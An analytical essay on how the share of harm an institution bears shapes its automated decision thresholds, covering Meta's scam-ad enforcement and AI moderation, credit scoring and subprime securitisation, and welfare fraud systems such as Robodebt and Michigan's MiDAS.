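Staff wrote down the reason for some other decisions. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. When computers flagged an ad from one of these agencies, Meta left it running until a person had checked it, which could take days. In May 2025, after staff found that accounts with this kind of protection were responsible for most of the spending in a sample of banned ads, one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

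Meta had already shown that it could do more. In the second half of 2024, a special team halved the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads, from 19% to 9%. According to one document, Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. He repeated that defence in Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, and added that the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams.

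There is therefore strong evidence that revenue influenced particular enforcement decisions, but weaker evidence that it influenced the threshold itself. Reuters also chose the extracts from a cache of documents that outsiders can't examine.

### When a government changes the price

Taiwan provides a better test of the formula than any memo, because its government changed *s*. Regulators there ordered platforms to verify all advertisers' identities and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Elsewhere, Meta had decided against universal verification, which it expected to cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue. The documents indicate that it could have introduced verification in any country in less than six weeks.

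Taiwan's digital ministry says that ads for investment scams then fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. The ministry had also built its own AI scanner and a website for reporting fraud, so the drop can't all be attributed to verification. Meta's own tests in places that required verification found an immediate fall of up to 29%, but also found that its systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, recovering much of the revenue. Taiwan had made harm to its own residents more expensive for Meta, and much of that harm moved to places where it still cost Meta little.

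In 2026 other governments and consumer groups tried to raise that cost. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April, and California's Santa Clara County did so in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Rhode Island followed in October, asking for civil penalties, the return of Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

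The legal dispute is partly about how much of the harm Meta must bear. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports an argument over Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from much liability for what others post. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta has also told a court that its terms don't commit it to the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content. When a Reuters reporter placed a test ad that promised impossible returns, Meta's software suggested adding the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since that date Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads. Such terms divide responsibility between Meta and its customers,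 but they don't necessarily protect Meta from victims or regulators.

The largest threat so far comes from the European Commission. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it. The risk had stayed largely the same through four annual assessments. The Commission wants better ways to identify who is behind an ad, such as verification, and more training and resources for human reviewers. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year.

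If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum would be over $12 billion, compared with the penalties of up to $1 billion anticipated in one of the leaked documents. Meta now appears to be moving towards verifying its advertisers. In November 2026 its policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan said that half of them were verified and that the company aims for 90%, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026).

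### Lawful posts removed by mistake

Ordinary posts bring a different problem, because removing one costs a platform almost no revenue. Let *W* be the loss to someone whose lawful post disappears, and let the company bear a share *r* of it. The company's threshold is then

*rW* / (*rW* + *sH*).

Self-interest can lead a company to set the threshold too low as well as too high. If *W* and *H* are both 20, a person who counted both losses in full would set the threshold at 0.5. But if governments and advertisers hold the company responsible for every harmful post, while users can make it bear only a quarter of their losses, the company will set the threshold at 5/25, or 0.2, and remove posts that are probably lawful.

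In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would have to meet a much higher confidence threshold before removing a post. They would keep searching for the most serious violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Meta was then removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful material under the new policy.

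By comparison, if Meta's fraud scores were calibrated, a 95% threshold meant that fewer than one in 20 of the advertisers it banned on those scores were honest. Meta had thus accepted more mistakes against people who posted for free than against paying advertisers. This doesn't prove that Meta favoured its customers, since a ban is much harsher than the loss of one post, but it is consistent with Meta taking its own costs into account.

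Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. One would expect these changes from a higher threshold, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives. But two quarters of data can't separate the effect of the new thresholds from changes in what people posted. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules, so some posts that used to count as violations no longer do. The fall in mistakes also doesn't prove that Meta judged posts better, since a company that removes half as many posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals.

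Whether the change corrected anything depends on what Meta had been getting wrong. If outside pressure had led it to remove too much, fewer wrongful removals brought it closer to its stated purpose of letting people speak. But the higher threshold that benefits someone whose joke stays up can harm someone whom strangers harass.

### Language models as moderators

In March 2026 Meta said it was introducing more advanced AI systems for moderation. By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. Meta might cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The models review ads as well as posts, and the change could save billions of dollars a year. People still usually handled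 appeals. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) adds that Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators. Such a model may learn the moderators' habits along with their judgment, and as Meta employs fewer moderators, it will have fewer new human decisions to train on.

Meta says its system made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers in its latest tests and found 10% more real violations, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. If both figures hold for the same material, they are better evidence of improvement than the 2025 results. Moving a threshold normally reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so a system that does better on both must be better at telling lawful posts from unlawful ones. The figures also compare the system with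 human reviewers, which is the right baseline. In August, Meta had also claimed that wrong review decisions were down by more than 60%, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026).

Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account in November. According to Harrison Dupré's summary, they complained that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, that they often take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Both accounts could be true, because an average across billions of posts can improve while moderation in a smaller language gets worse, and a test of first decisions doesn't measure how long a wrong decision stands. The staff's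 evidence is anecdotal, and Meta's averages don't show how errors are distributed across languages.

Language models could also weaken one legitimate reason for a high threshold, which is that a careful second look at every suspicious advertiser costs too much. If a model can read an advertiser's website and past ads for a few cents, a platform can gather more evidence before deciding whether to ban an advertiser on a 60% suspicion.

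Even if a model could identify every scammer in the earlier table with certainty, whom a company bans would still depend on *s*. A company that bore all the harm would ban all 578 scammers and no honest advertisers, reducing its cost from 24,220 to 11,560. A company that bore a tenth of the harm would ban nobody, because each scammer would bring in 20 and cost it 10.

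## Replacing staff judgment with a score: credit

Lenders, like social media companies, differ in how much of the harm from their decisions they bear. Some keep the loans they make and lose money when borrowers default, while others sell the loans, so the buyer takes most of the loss. Both kinds have replaced much of their staff's judgment with credit scores, and the results have been very different.

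### What a score records and what an officer knows

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) describes how the FICO score, the most widely used in America, works. Software from the Fair Isaac Corporation reads a person's credit report, including the types of credit they use and how much they owe, but ignores their income and savings. It estimates the probability that the person will have trouble in the next two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. It then converts that probability into a number, nearly always between 500 and 800, with higher numbers for safer borrowers.

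Developers commonly scale such scores by the odds of staying out of trouble:

score = *A* + *B* ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*],

where *p* is the probability of trouble and *A* and *B* set the scale. Suppose that 620 means odds of 8 to 1 and that every 40 points double the odds. Then 11.1% of people with a score of 620 will get into trouble, and 5.9% of those with 660. At 619 the figure is 11.3%, so applicants on either side of a cutoff at 620 are almost equally risky.

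Before credit scores, loan officers relied on interviews and local knowledge. Some of what they learned was soft information, which a lender can't easily document or prove to anyone else, such as a suspicion that the applicant will soon lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. Relying on officers' judgment also let them favour people they knew. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, quote an article on community banking in which the typical borrower is someone "you went to high school with". An officer on commission is also paid when the loan closes, whether or not the borrower later repays.

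### A car lender that kept its loans

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from a company that sold used cars on credit, at interest rates of nearly 30%, to people with low incomes or poor credit records. It collected the payments itself, so it lost money when buyers defaulted. Until June 2001 its dealerships didn't look at credit reports. Staff asked applicants about income, work and family, wrote down little of what they heard, and required at least $600 down from everyone. The company then began to calculate its own score from credit-bureau data and use it to set the minimum down payment, which was up to $1,500 for the riskiest applicants.

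Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, compared the year 2000 with the 12 months from July 2001. The score separated borrowers well. In the safest third, 50% repaid in full, compared with 31% in the riskiest third. Profit per loan rose by about $1,000, on an average loan of about $9,000.

| Average change per buyer | Safest applicants | Riskiest applicants |
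|---|---|---|
| Down payment | +$234 | +$309 |
| Later loan payments | about +$950 | +$1,021 |
| Money recovered after defaults | +$306 | about +$60 |
| Cost of the car to the company | +$431 | +$184 |
| Profit | +$1,059 | +$1,205 |

The two gains had different causes. Before scoring was introduced, almost one in four of the riskiest applicants bought a car, and 70% of those buyers defaulted. Afterwards, fewer than half as many bought, and 62% of them defaulted. For every 100 such applicants, the higher down payment prevented roughly ten defaults and stopped roughly three people who would have paid from buying.

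The safest applicants defaulted about as often as before, but the company now lent them more and sold them better cars. The price of those cars rose by $1,125 while the company's cost rose by $431, so the buyers paid for part of the extra profit. The more accurate score helped the company find good customers, but the company didn't have to share the benefit with them.

Dealers kept some discretion, since they still helped each buyer choose a car within the range the score allowed. The 2009 draft found little sign that dealerships' profits had become more alike. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), found that the differences had narrowed with scoring, which suggests that scoring made up for weak local knowledge at some dealerships. The study has no comparison group of lenders without scoring, and the economy slowed between the two periods. But when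 Einav and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and house prices, the estimated gains grew.

### Lenders who never meet the applicant

A lender that decides by algorithm might not discriminate, even if loan officers do. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that discrimination led American mortgage lenders to turn down 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applicants between 2009 and 2015. They found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders ("fintechs").

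Minority borrowers, however, paid on average 7.9 basis points more in interest on mortgages for a first purchase, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. In the published version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) put the total extra interest at over $450 million a year. The gap was about as large at fintechs as at other lenders on loans that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, but it was smaller at fintechs on some loans that the Federal Housing Administration insures.

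Lenders' self-interest may explain the difference between approvals and prices. A lender loses business when a prejudiced loan officer rejects a creditworthy applicant, so removing that prejudice raises its profit. But it makes more money by overcharging borrowers who don't shop around, and software can find those borrowers without knowing their race.

Later work suggests officers' prejudice now accounts for less of the gap in approvals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential data that included recommendations from race-blind automated underwriting systems, the software that assesses whether a mortgage meets a buyer's or insurer's requirements. The systems approved minority applicants less often because those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the property's value. Risk factors in the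 data explained most of the disparity in lenders' refusals. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and factors missing from the data explained at least part of it. Replacing the remaining officers would therefore close little of the gap in approvals.

Howell and colleagues studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which the United States created in 2020 to support small firms during the pandemic. Credit risk played no part because the government guaranteed all of the roughly $800 billion in loans that private lenders issued. A formula fixed the size of each loan. Lenders only had to check payroll and identity and decide whom to serve first, so the study tests the automation of paperwork, not the prediction of default.

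The fees gave banks a reason to neglect small firms. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000, which is $767 on the median fintech loan of $15,338. A lender would lose money on that loan if an employee's time processing it cost $1,000, but would make $667 if software processed it for $100. Small loans went disproportionately to Black-owned firms, so cheaper processing alone would have narrowed the racial gap.

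Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech loans, compared with 3.3% of small banks' loans. Howell and colleagues also followed smaller banks that automated partway through the program. The share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate. Controlling for loan size and the firm's location and type reduced the effect to 4.3 points, still nearly a doubling. The effect was larger in places with more racial hostility, measured by indicators such as racist internet searches.

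Another test used about 280,000 completed applications that an online marketplace, Lendio, had sent to different lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan from conventional lenders, but just as likely to get one from fintechs. Applicants didn't choose the lender, so their preferences can't explain this gap. The researchers estimated owners' race from names and locations, but a loan officer who sees only the paperwork is guessing from much the same information.

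The guarantee that removed credit risk also removed much of lenders' reason to look for fraud. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the program's loans for warning signs such as unregistered businesses and several firms at one home address. According to Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, they found at least one sign in 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, and in 23% of fintech loans. A warning sign doesn't prove fraud, and one fintech, Capital Plus, complained that the study had counted loans it never made. Howell and colleagues found no evidence that differences in fraud explained their racial results.

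Automated lenders could still be careful. Square and Intuit had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans. In comments to Financial Advisor, Griffin attributed this to their procedures and reputations. Fintechs as a group wrongly refused fewer firms than conventional banks did, but approved more loans that they should have questioned. Of these two errors, only wrongly refusing a firm cost them a fee.

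### When the lender sells the loan

By 2006, lenders were selling most American subprime mortgages, meaning mortgages to riskier borrowers. Through securitisation, financial firms pooled these loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Suppose a careful interview costs a lender *c* and has a probability *q* of stopping a loan that would have defaulted with a loss of *L*. If the lender bears a share *s* of that loss, the interview pays for itself when

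*sqL* > *c*.

With *c* = $200, *q* = 1% and *L* = $50,000, a lender that keeps the loan expects the $200 interview to save it $500, so it does the interview. A lender that bears only a fifth of the loss expects to save $100, so it skips the interview. The investor who bears the rest can see the borrower's score but not whether anyone asked about her job.

Keys and colleagues looked for this effect at a score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had cautioned lenders against lending below that score, and the researchers argued that investors in subprime loans had adopted it as a rule of thumb. Among loans from 2001 to 2006 for which borrowers had supplied little documentation, lenders securitised more than twice as many just above 620 as just below. The loans just above should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted 10–25% more often, relative to an average default rate of 5%. For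 fully documented loans the comparable cutoff was 600, and there the number of loans jumped but defaults didn't. That fits the theory, since an officer has less to discover when the applicant has already proved her income.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the cause in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. The original data contained only loans lenders had sold. In data that also included loans lenders had kept, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not. They argue that lenders used the cutoff to decide whom to examine closely, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told them to. The inequality above is consistent with this. As scores rise, *q* falls, and at some point even a lender that bears the whole loss will stop doing interviews, so defaults will jump at the cutoff even in a well-run office.

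Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, using data on both sold and kept loans, and still found that selling loans weakened the screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman had already objected to singling out that group, because the paperwork a lender demands is part of its screening. Both sides accept that lenders examined applicants less closely above the 620 line. The jump at 620 is weak evidence that selling the loans was the reason, and the argument that it was depends more on what happened across the whole market.

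Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime loans over the decade to 2006. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Lenders were increasingly pricing loans on what investors could see. The published version (2015) concludes that lenders had come to ignore other information relevant to repayment.

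This change undermined the statistical models that investors used to predict defaults. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score and 100 of them would default. An interviewer turns away 60 of those 100 and, by mistake, 40 of the others. The lender makes 900 loans, 40 of them fail, and a model fitted to these records predicts a default rate of 4.4% for that score. If the lender then stops interviewing and lends to everyone, the rate rises to 10%. The applicants, their scores and the model are the same, but the 4.4% estimate depended on the interviewer's screening, which the model did not include as a variable.

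Rajan and colleagues found that a model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, and that its errors grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest among borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information mattered most. Falling house prices also raised defaults, but about half the error remained after the researchers accounted for prices and kept refitting the model to newer loans. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

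The car company and the subprime mortgage lenders both replaced interviews with scores that contained real information about risk. The car company lost money on each bad loan, so it had reason to build its own score and act on what it learned about defaults. A mortgage lender that sold its loans profited as long as the applicant's numbers met the loan buyer's requirements. It used the score as a pass mark, and could only lose money by finding out anything that might spoil a sale. Who bore the loss therefore explains much of why scores corrected lending at the car company but entrenched bad lending in subprime mortgages, although the two markets also differed in other ways.

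### Thin files

A lender that bears the loss on bad loans has a reason to predict repayment accurately, but it may still lack the data to do so. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and backgrounds. To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, they looked at how those people handled other debts, such as car loans. A widely used score was 7–9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, using a common measure of how often a score ranks someone who repays above someone who defaults.

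Fitting a separate model to each group, or using machine learning on hundreds of details from the credit reports, left the gap in accuracy nearly unchanged. Some files were thin, with few loans or few years of history, and such differences in the records explained about half of the gap.

Noise harms good applicants because a sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight. In a standard model, the lender's estimate of an applicant's quality is

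*m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*), with *λ* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ν*²).

Here *m* is the average quality in the applicant's group, *x* is the quality the score indicates, *σ* is the spread of true quality and *ν* is the spread of the score's errors. Suppose *m* is 50 in two groups and the lender approves anyone whose estimated quality is above 60. In the first group *ν* equals *σ*, so *λ* is 0.5, and an applicant with an *x* of 80 gets an estimate of 65 and a loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the errors are 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If *ν* is 2.2 times *σ* in the second group, *λ* falls to 0.17, and an applicant with the same *x* gets an estimate of 55 and is refused.

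The lender in this example has no prejudice and keeps all the risk, yet it still turns away a good borrower. Blattner and Nelson calculate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would be loans that were worth making all along. The problem is also circular, because a person who can't borrow doesn't build the record that would earn her a better score. A loan officer who knew the applicant might have broken that cycle, but evidence from pandemic lending suggests that small banks often didn't do so for Black-owned firms.

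### Underwriting and fair-lending rules since 2025

Fannie Mae has dropped the 620 minimum credit score for loans that go through its automated system, Desktop Underwriter. According to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), the system has relied since 16 November 2025 on its own analysis of a range of risk factors, whatever the applicant's score. This could help people whose scores understate their reliability, and it removes one obvious cutoff at which a lender might stop examining an applicant.

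The same update widened the relief that Fannie Mae gives lenders from "representations and warranties", the promises about a loan's quality that can oblige a lender to buy back a bad loan. This lowers the lender's *s* in the inequality above, and with it the incentive to investigate. An important difference from 2006 is that Fannie Mae, which runs the model, also bears much of the loss when the model is wrong, because it guarantees the loans it buys. Loans made under the new policy are at most about a year old, too recent to show whether that is enough.

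Language models could in principle read what a score leaves out, such as a letter explaining that a run of missed payments followed an illness. They could also bring back a loan officer's prejudices. In an experiment at Lehigh University, researchers gave leading commercial models mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions reduced the disparity. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result doesn't show how current ones behave, but it is a reason to test them.

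American law treats the Lehigh result and the thin-file problem differently. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and some other characteristics. A lender whose model gives a worse answer because an application mentions race commits disparate treatment, which remains illegal. A race-blind score that works less well for minority applicants raises a question of disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2018) notes that the Act's regulations require scoring systems to be "demonstrably and statistically sound", but a score can be sound on average and still noisier for some people.

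In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many lenders, issued a rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Act from 21 July. KPMG (2026) explains that the agency now reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race as excluding the unintended effects of a lender's actions. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept this reading.

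The change gives lenders less reason to fix errors that fall mainly on one group. A lender that keeps its loans still has a commercial reason to find good borrowers with little credit history, but gathering better data costs money, and a competitor can win the customer once her record improves. The rule also restricts special lending programs for groups that have had trouble getting credit. The National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), argues that the rule practically eliminates those run for profit. Such programs were one way for people without a credit history to get a first loan and start building one.

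## Cutting human checks to meet savings targets: welfare fraud detection

Unlike a lender that keeps its loans and loses money when it misjudges an applicant, a welfare agency loses very little when it wrongly accuses a claimant. If the claimant pays without arguing, the agency's accounts show a saving. Australia, Michigan and Britain all compared benefit records with tax, wage or travel records to find overpaid claimants. In each case the agency stopped payments or demanded money before anyone had properly checked the matches, and claimants had to prove they had done nothing wrong.

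### What a check is worth to the agency

Comparing two databases costs almost nothing per claim, so an agency that used to find hundreds of suspects can find tens of thousands. Officials multiply the number of suspects by a typical overpayment, and the result goes into the government's budget as expected savings. But a match is only a reason to look into a claim. Someone still has to read the payslips or telephone the employer, and the agency may not have enough trained staff to do that for every match. It can hire more people, admit that it will save less, or stop checking. If it stops, claimants must disprove the accusation themselves, which sometimes requires documents they threw away years ago.

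An agency judged on savings has a reason to stop even if checking is cheap. Let *c* be the cost of checking one flagged claim before any payment stops, and *q* the share of flagged claimants who are in fact eligible. Of those eligible people, a share *u* never contest the decision, and each of them adds *S* to the recorded savings. Each of the others costs the agency *k* in calls and letters. The check improves the agency's own figures only if

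*q*[(1 − *u*)*k* − *uS*] > *c*.

Suppose 60% of flagged claimants are eligible, 5% of those never contest the decision, a complaint costs £20 to deal with, and each stopped claim counts as a saving of £1,000. The left side is 0.6 × (£19 − £50), or −£18.60. The agency's figures would look better without the check even if the check were free, because the check would remove more in false savings than it saved in complaint costs. If the agency could not count false savings and had to count £200 of hardship for every eligible person it cut off, the left side would be £131.40, enough to justify quite a thorough check.

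Few officials would reason like this openly. Haste or understaffing can lead to the same result even in an agency where nobody wants false savings.

### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services therefore used income averaging. It spread a person's pay evenly over the fortnights, worked out the benefit due at that income, and treated any benefit paid above that amount as a debt. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* report, the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

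A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. The claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

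| While she was on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, averaging would have produced the right debt. The tax record is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one is to check payslips or bank statements. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many benefit claimants have lost a job or work irregular hours.

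Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. The scheme passed that work to claimants, some of whom had to account for jobs they had left years earlier. The department could also add a penalty, but the law required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have been that the averaged debt itself proved this failure. The royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group.

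Government lawyers had seen the legal problem before the scheme began. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that Human Services described the plan in an internal minute in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In November, lawyers advised a second department, Social Services, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on at the time. In January 2015, Human Services told its minister, Marise Payne, in a brief that averaging might require a change in the law.

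Parliament made no such change, but Cabinet approved the proposal for the 2015–16 budget. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), later investigated that process. In the budget papers, the government estimated that the package containing the proposal would save A$1.7 billion over five years. From then on, asking for payslips before raising a debt would have put part of those savings at risk.

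Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the royal commission, drew the same connection. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers" who wanted savings. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A royal commission can compel witnesses and documents, so its findings are firmer evidence of motive than the leaked extracts about Meta.

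Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. That December the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, said of people with welfare debts on national television: "We will find you, we will track you down." The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government then chose to "double down" and falsely maintained that the system had not changed. By the phase counts in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), some 929,000 of about 1.15 million reviews, or four in five, came after that point. A Labor government wrote this response about its opponents' scheme, but the numbers come from the commission's exhibits.

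According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the government did not say it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

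By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. These figures are compatible because many people had paid only part of their debt, or none of it, when the scheme ended.

A first settlement in 2020 was worth A$1.2 billion. In June 2026 a court approved another, the largest in an Australian class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is well above the savings the government had budgeted for. Compensation can count as income in a benefits test, so in September the government proposed a bill to exempt the payments to about 125,000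 people from tax and income tests, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. Parliament passed the bill that month, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

### MiDAS: fraud by questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency at first had the opposite problem, because it failed to act on overpayments. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a deep recession. State auditors found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

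In October 2013 the agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* recounts that the state laid off many of its staff in favour of the software. According to a state report quoted in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), MiDAS was designed to operate "without human intervention".

MiDAS compared claims with other records, such as the wages that employers report each quarter. Claimants alleged that it then spread their income across weeks in which they hadn't earned it, according to a summary of a federal appeal ruling (Midpage, 2019). Robodebt made the same mistake on a larger scale. A man who worked in January, lost his job and claimed benefit in March would seem to have been working while he claimed. The agency later acknowledged that some claimants had not earned the wages in the weeks of their claims.

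When the system found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Its programmed rules counted failing to return the form or ticking certain answers as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Some of the claims dated back to 2007, Kohl writes, and many of the accused had not dealt with the agency for six years or more. Many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer opened, so the software treated people as guilty of fraud for not answering notices they had probably never seen.

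Fraud carried a penalty of 400% of the benefits received, on top of repayment. Someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 plus interest. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran, had received $8,946, and the agency charged him another $43,846. Michigan later reduced the penalty to 100%.

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who collected unemployment benefits for about six months. In December 2014, nine months after the benefits ended, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910, although he had been eligible the whole time. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. It cancelled its decision on 30 September, three weeks after he filed a class action, and later returned the money.

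The agency put the penalties and interest it collected into a special fund. The fund held about $3 million in 2011, $69 million one year after MiDAS started, and about $155 million by 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The legislature took $10 million from it that year to help balance the state budget. Some of the growth came from penalties on people who had committed fraud. But the state's finances benefited from each fraud finding, right or wrong, as long as nobody successfully contested it.

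Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93%, mostly because they refer to different cases.

| Cases, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-only cases, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-only cases without an appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases with an investigator, without an appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% |

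The 93% comes from the first review. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union body, the agency reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 findings that the system had flagged and reversed 20,965. The rest of the table comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers every fraud penalty that claimants hadn't appealed. If the first batch is part of the 40,195 computer-only cases, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the others, which brings the average down to 85%. Kohl applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, far more than the first review covered. The better overall figure is 70%, or 43,928 reversals, as reported in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

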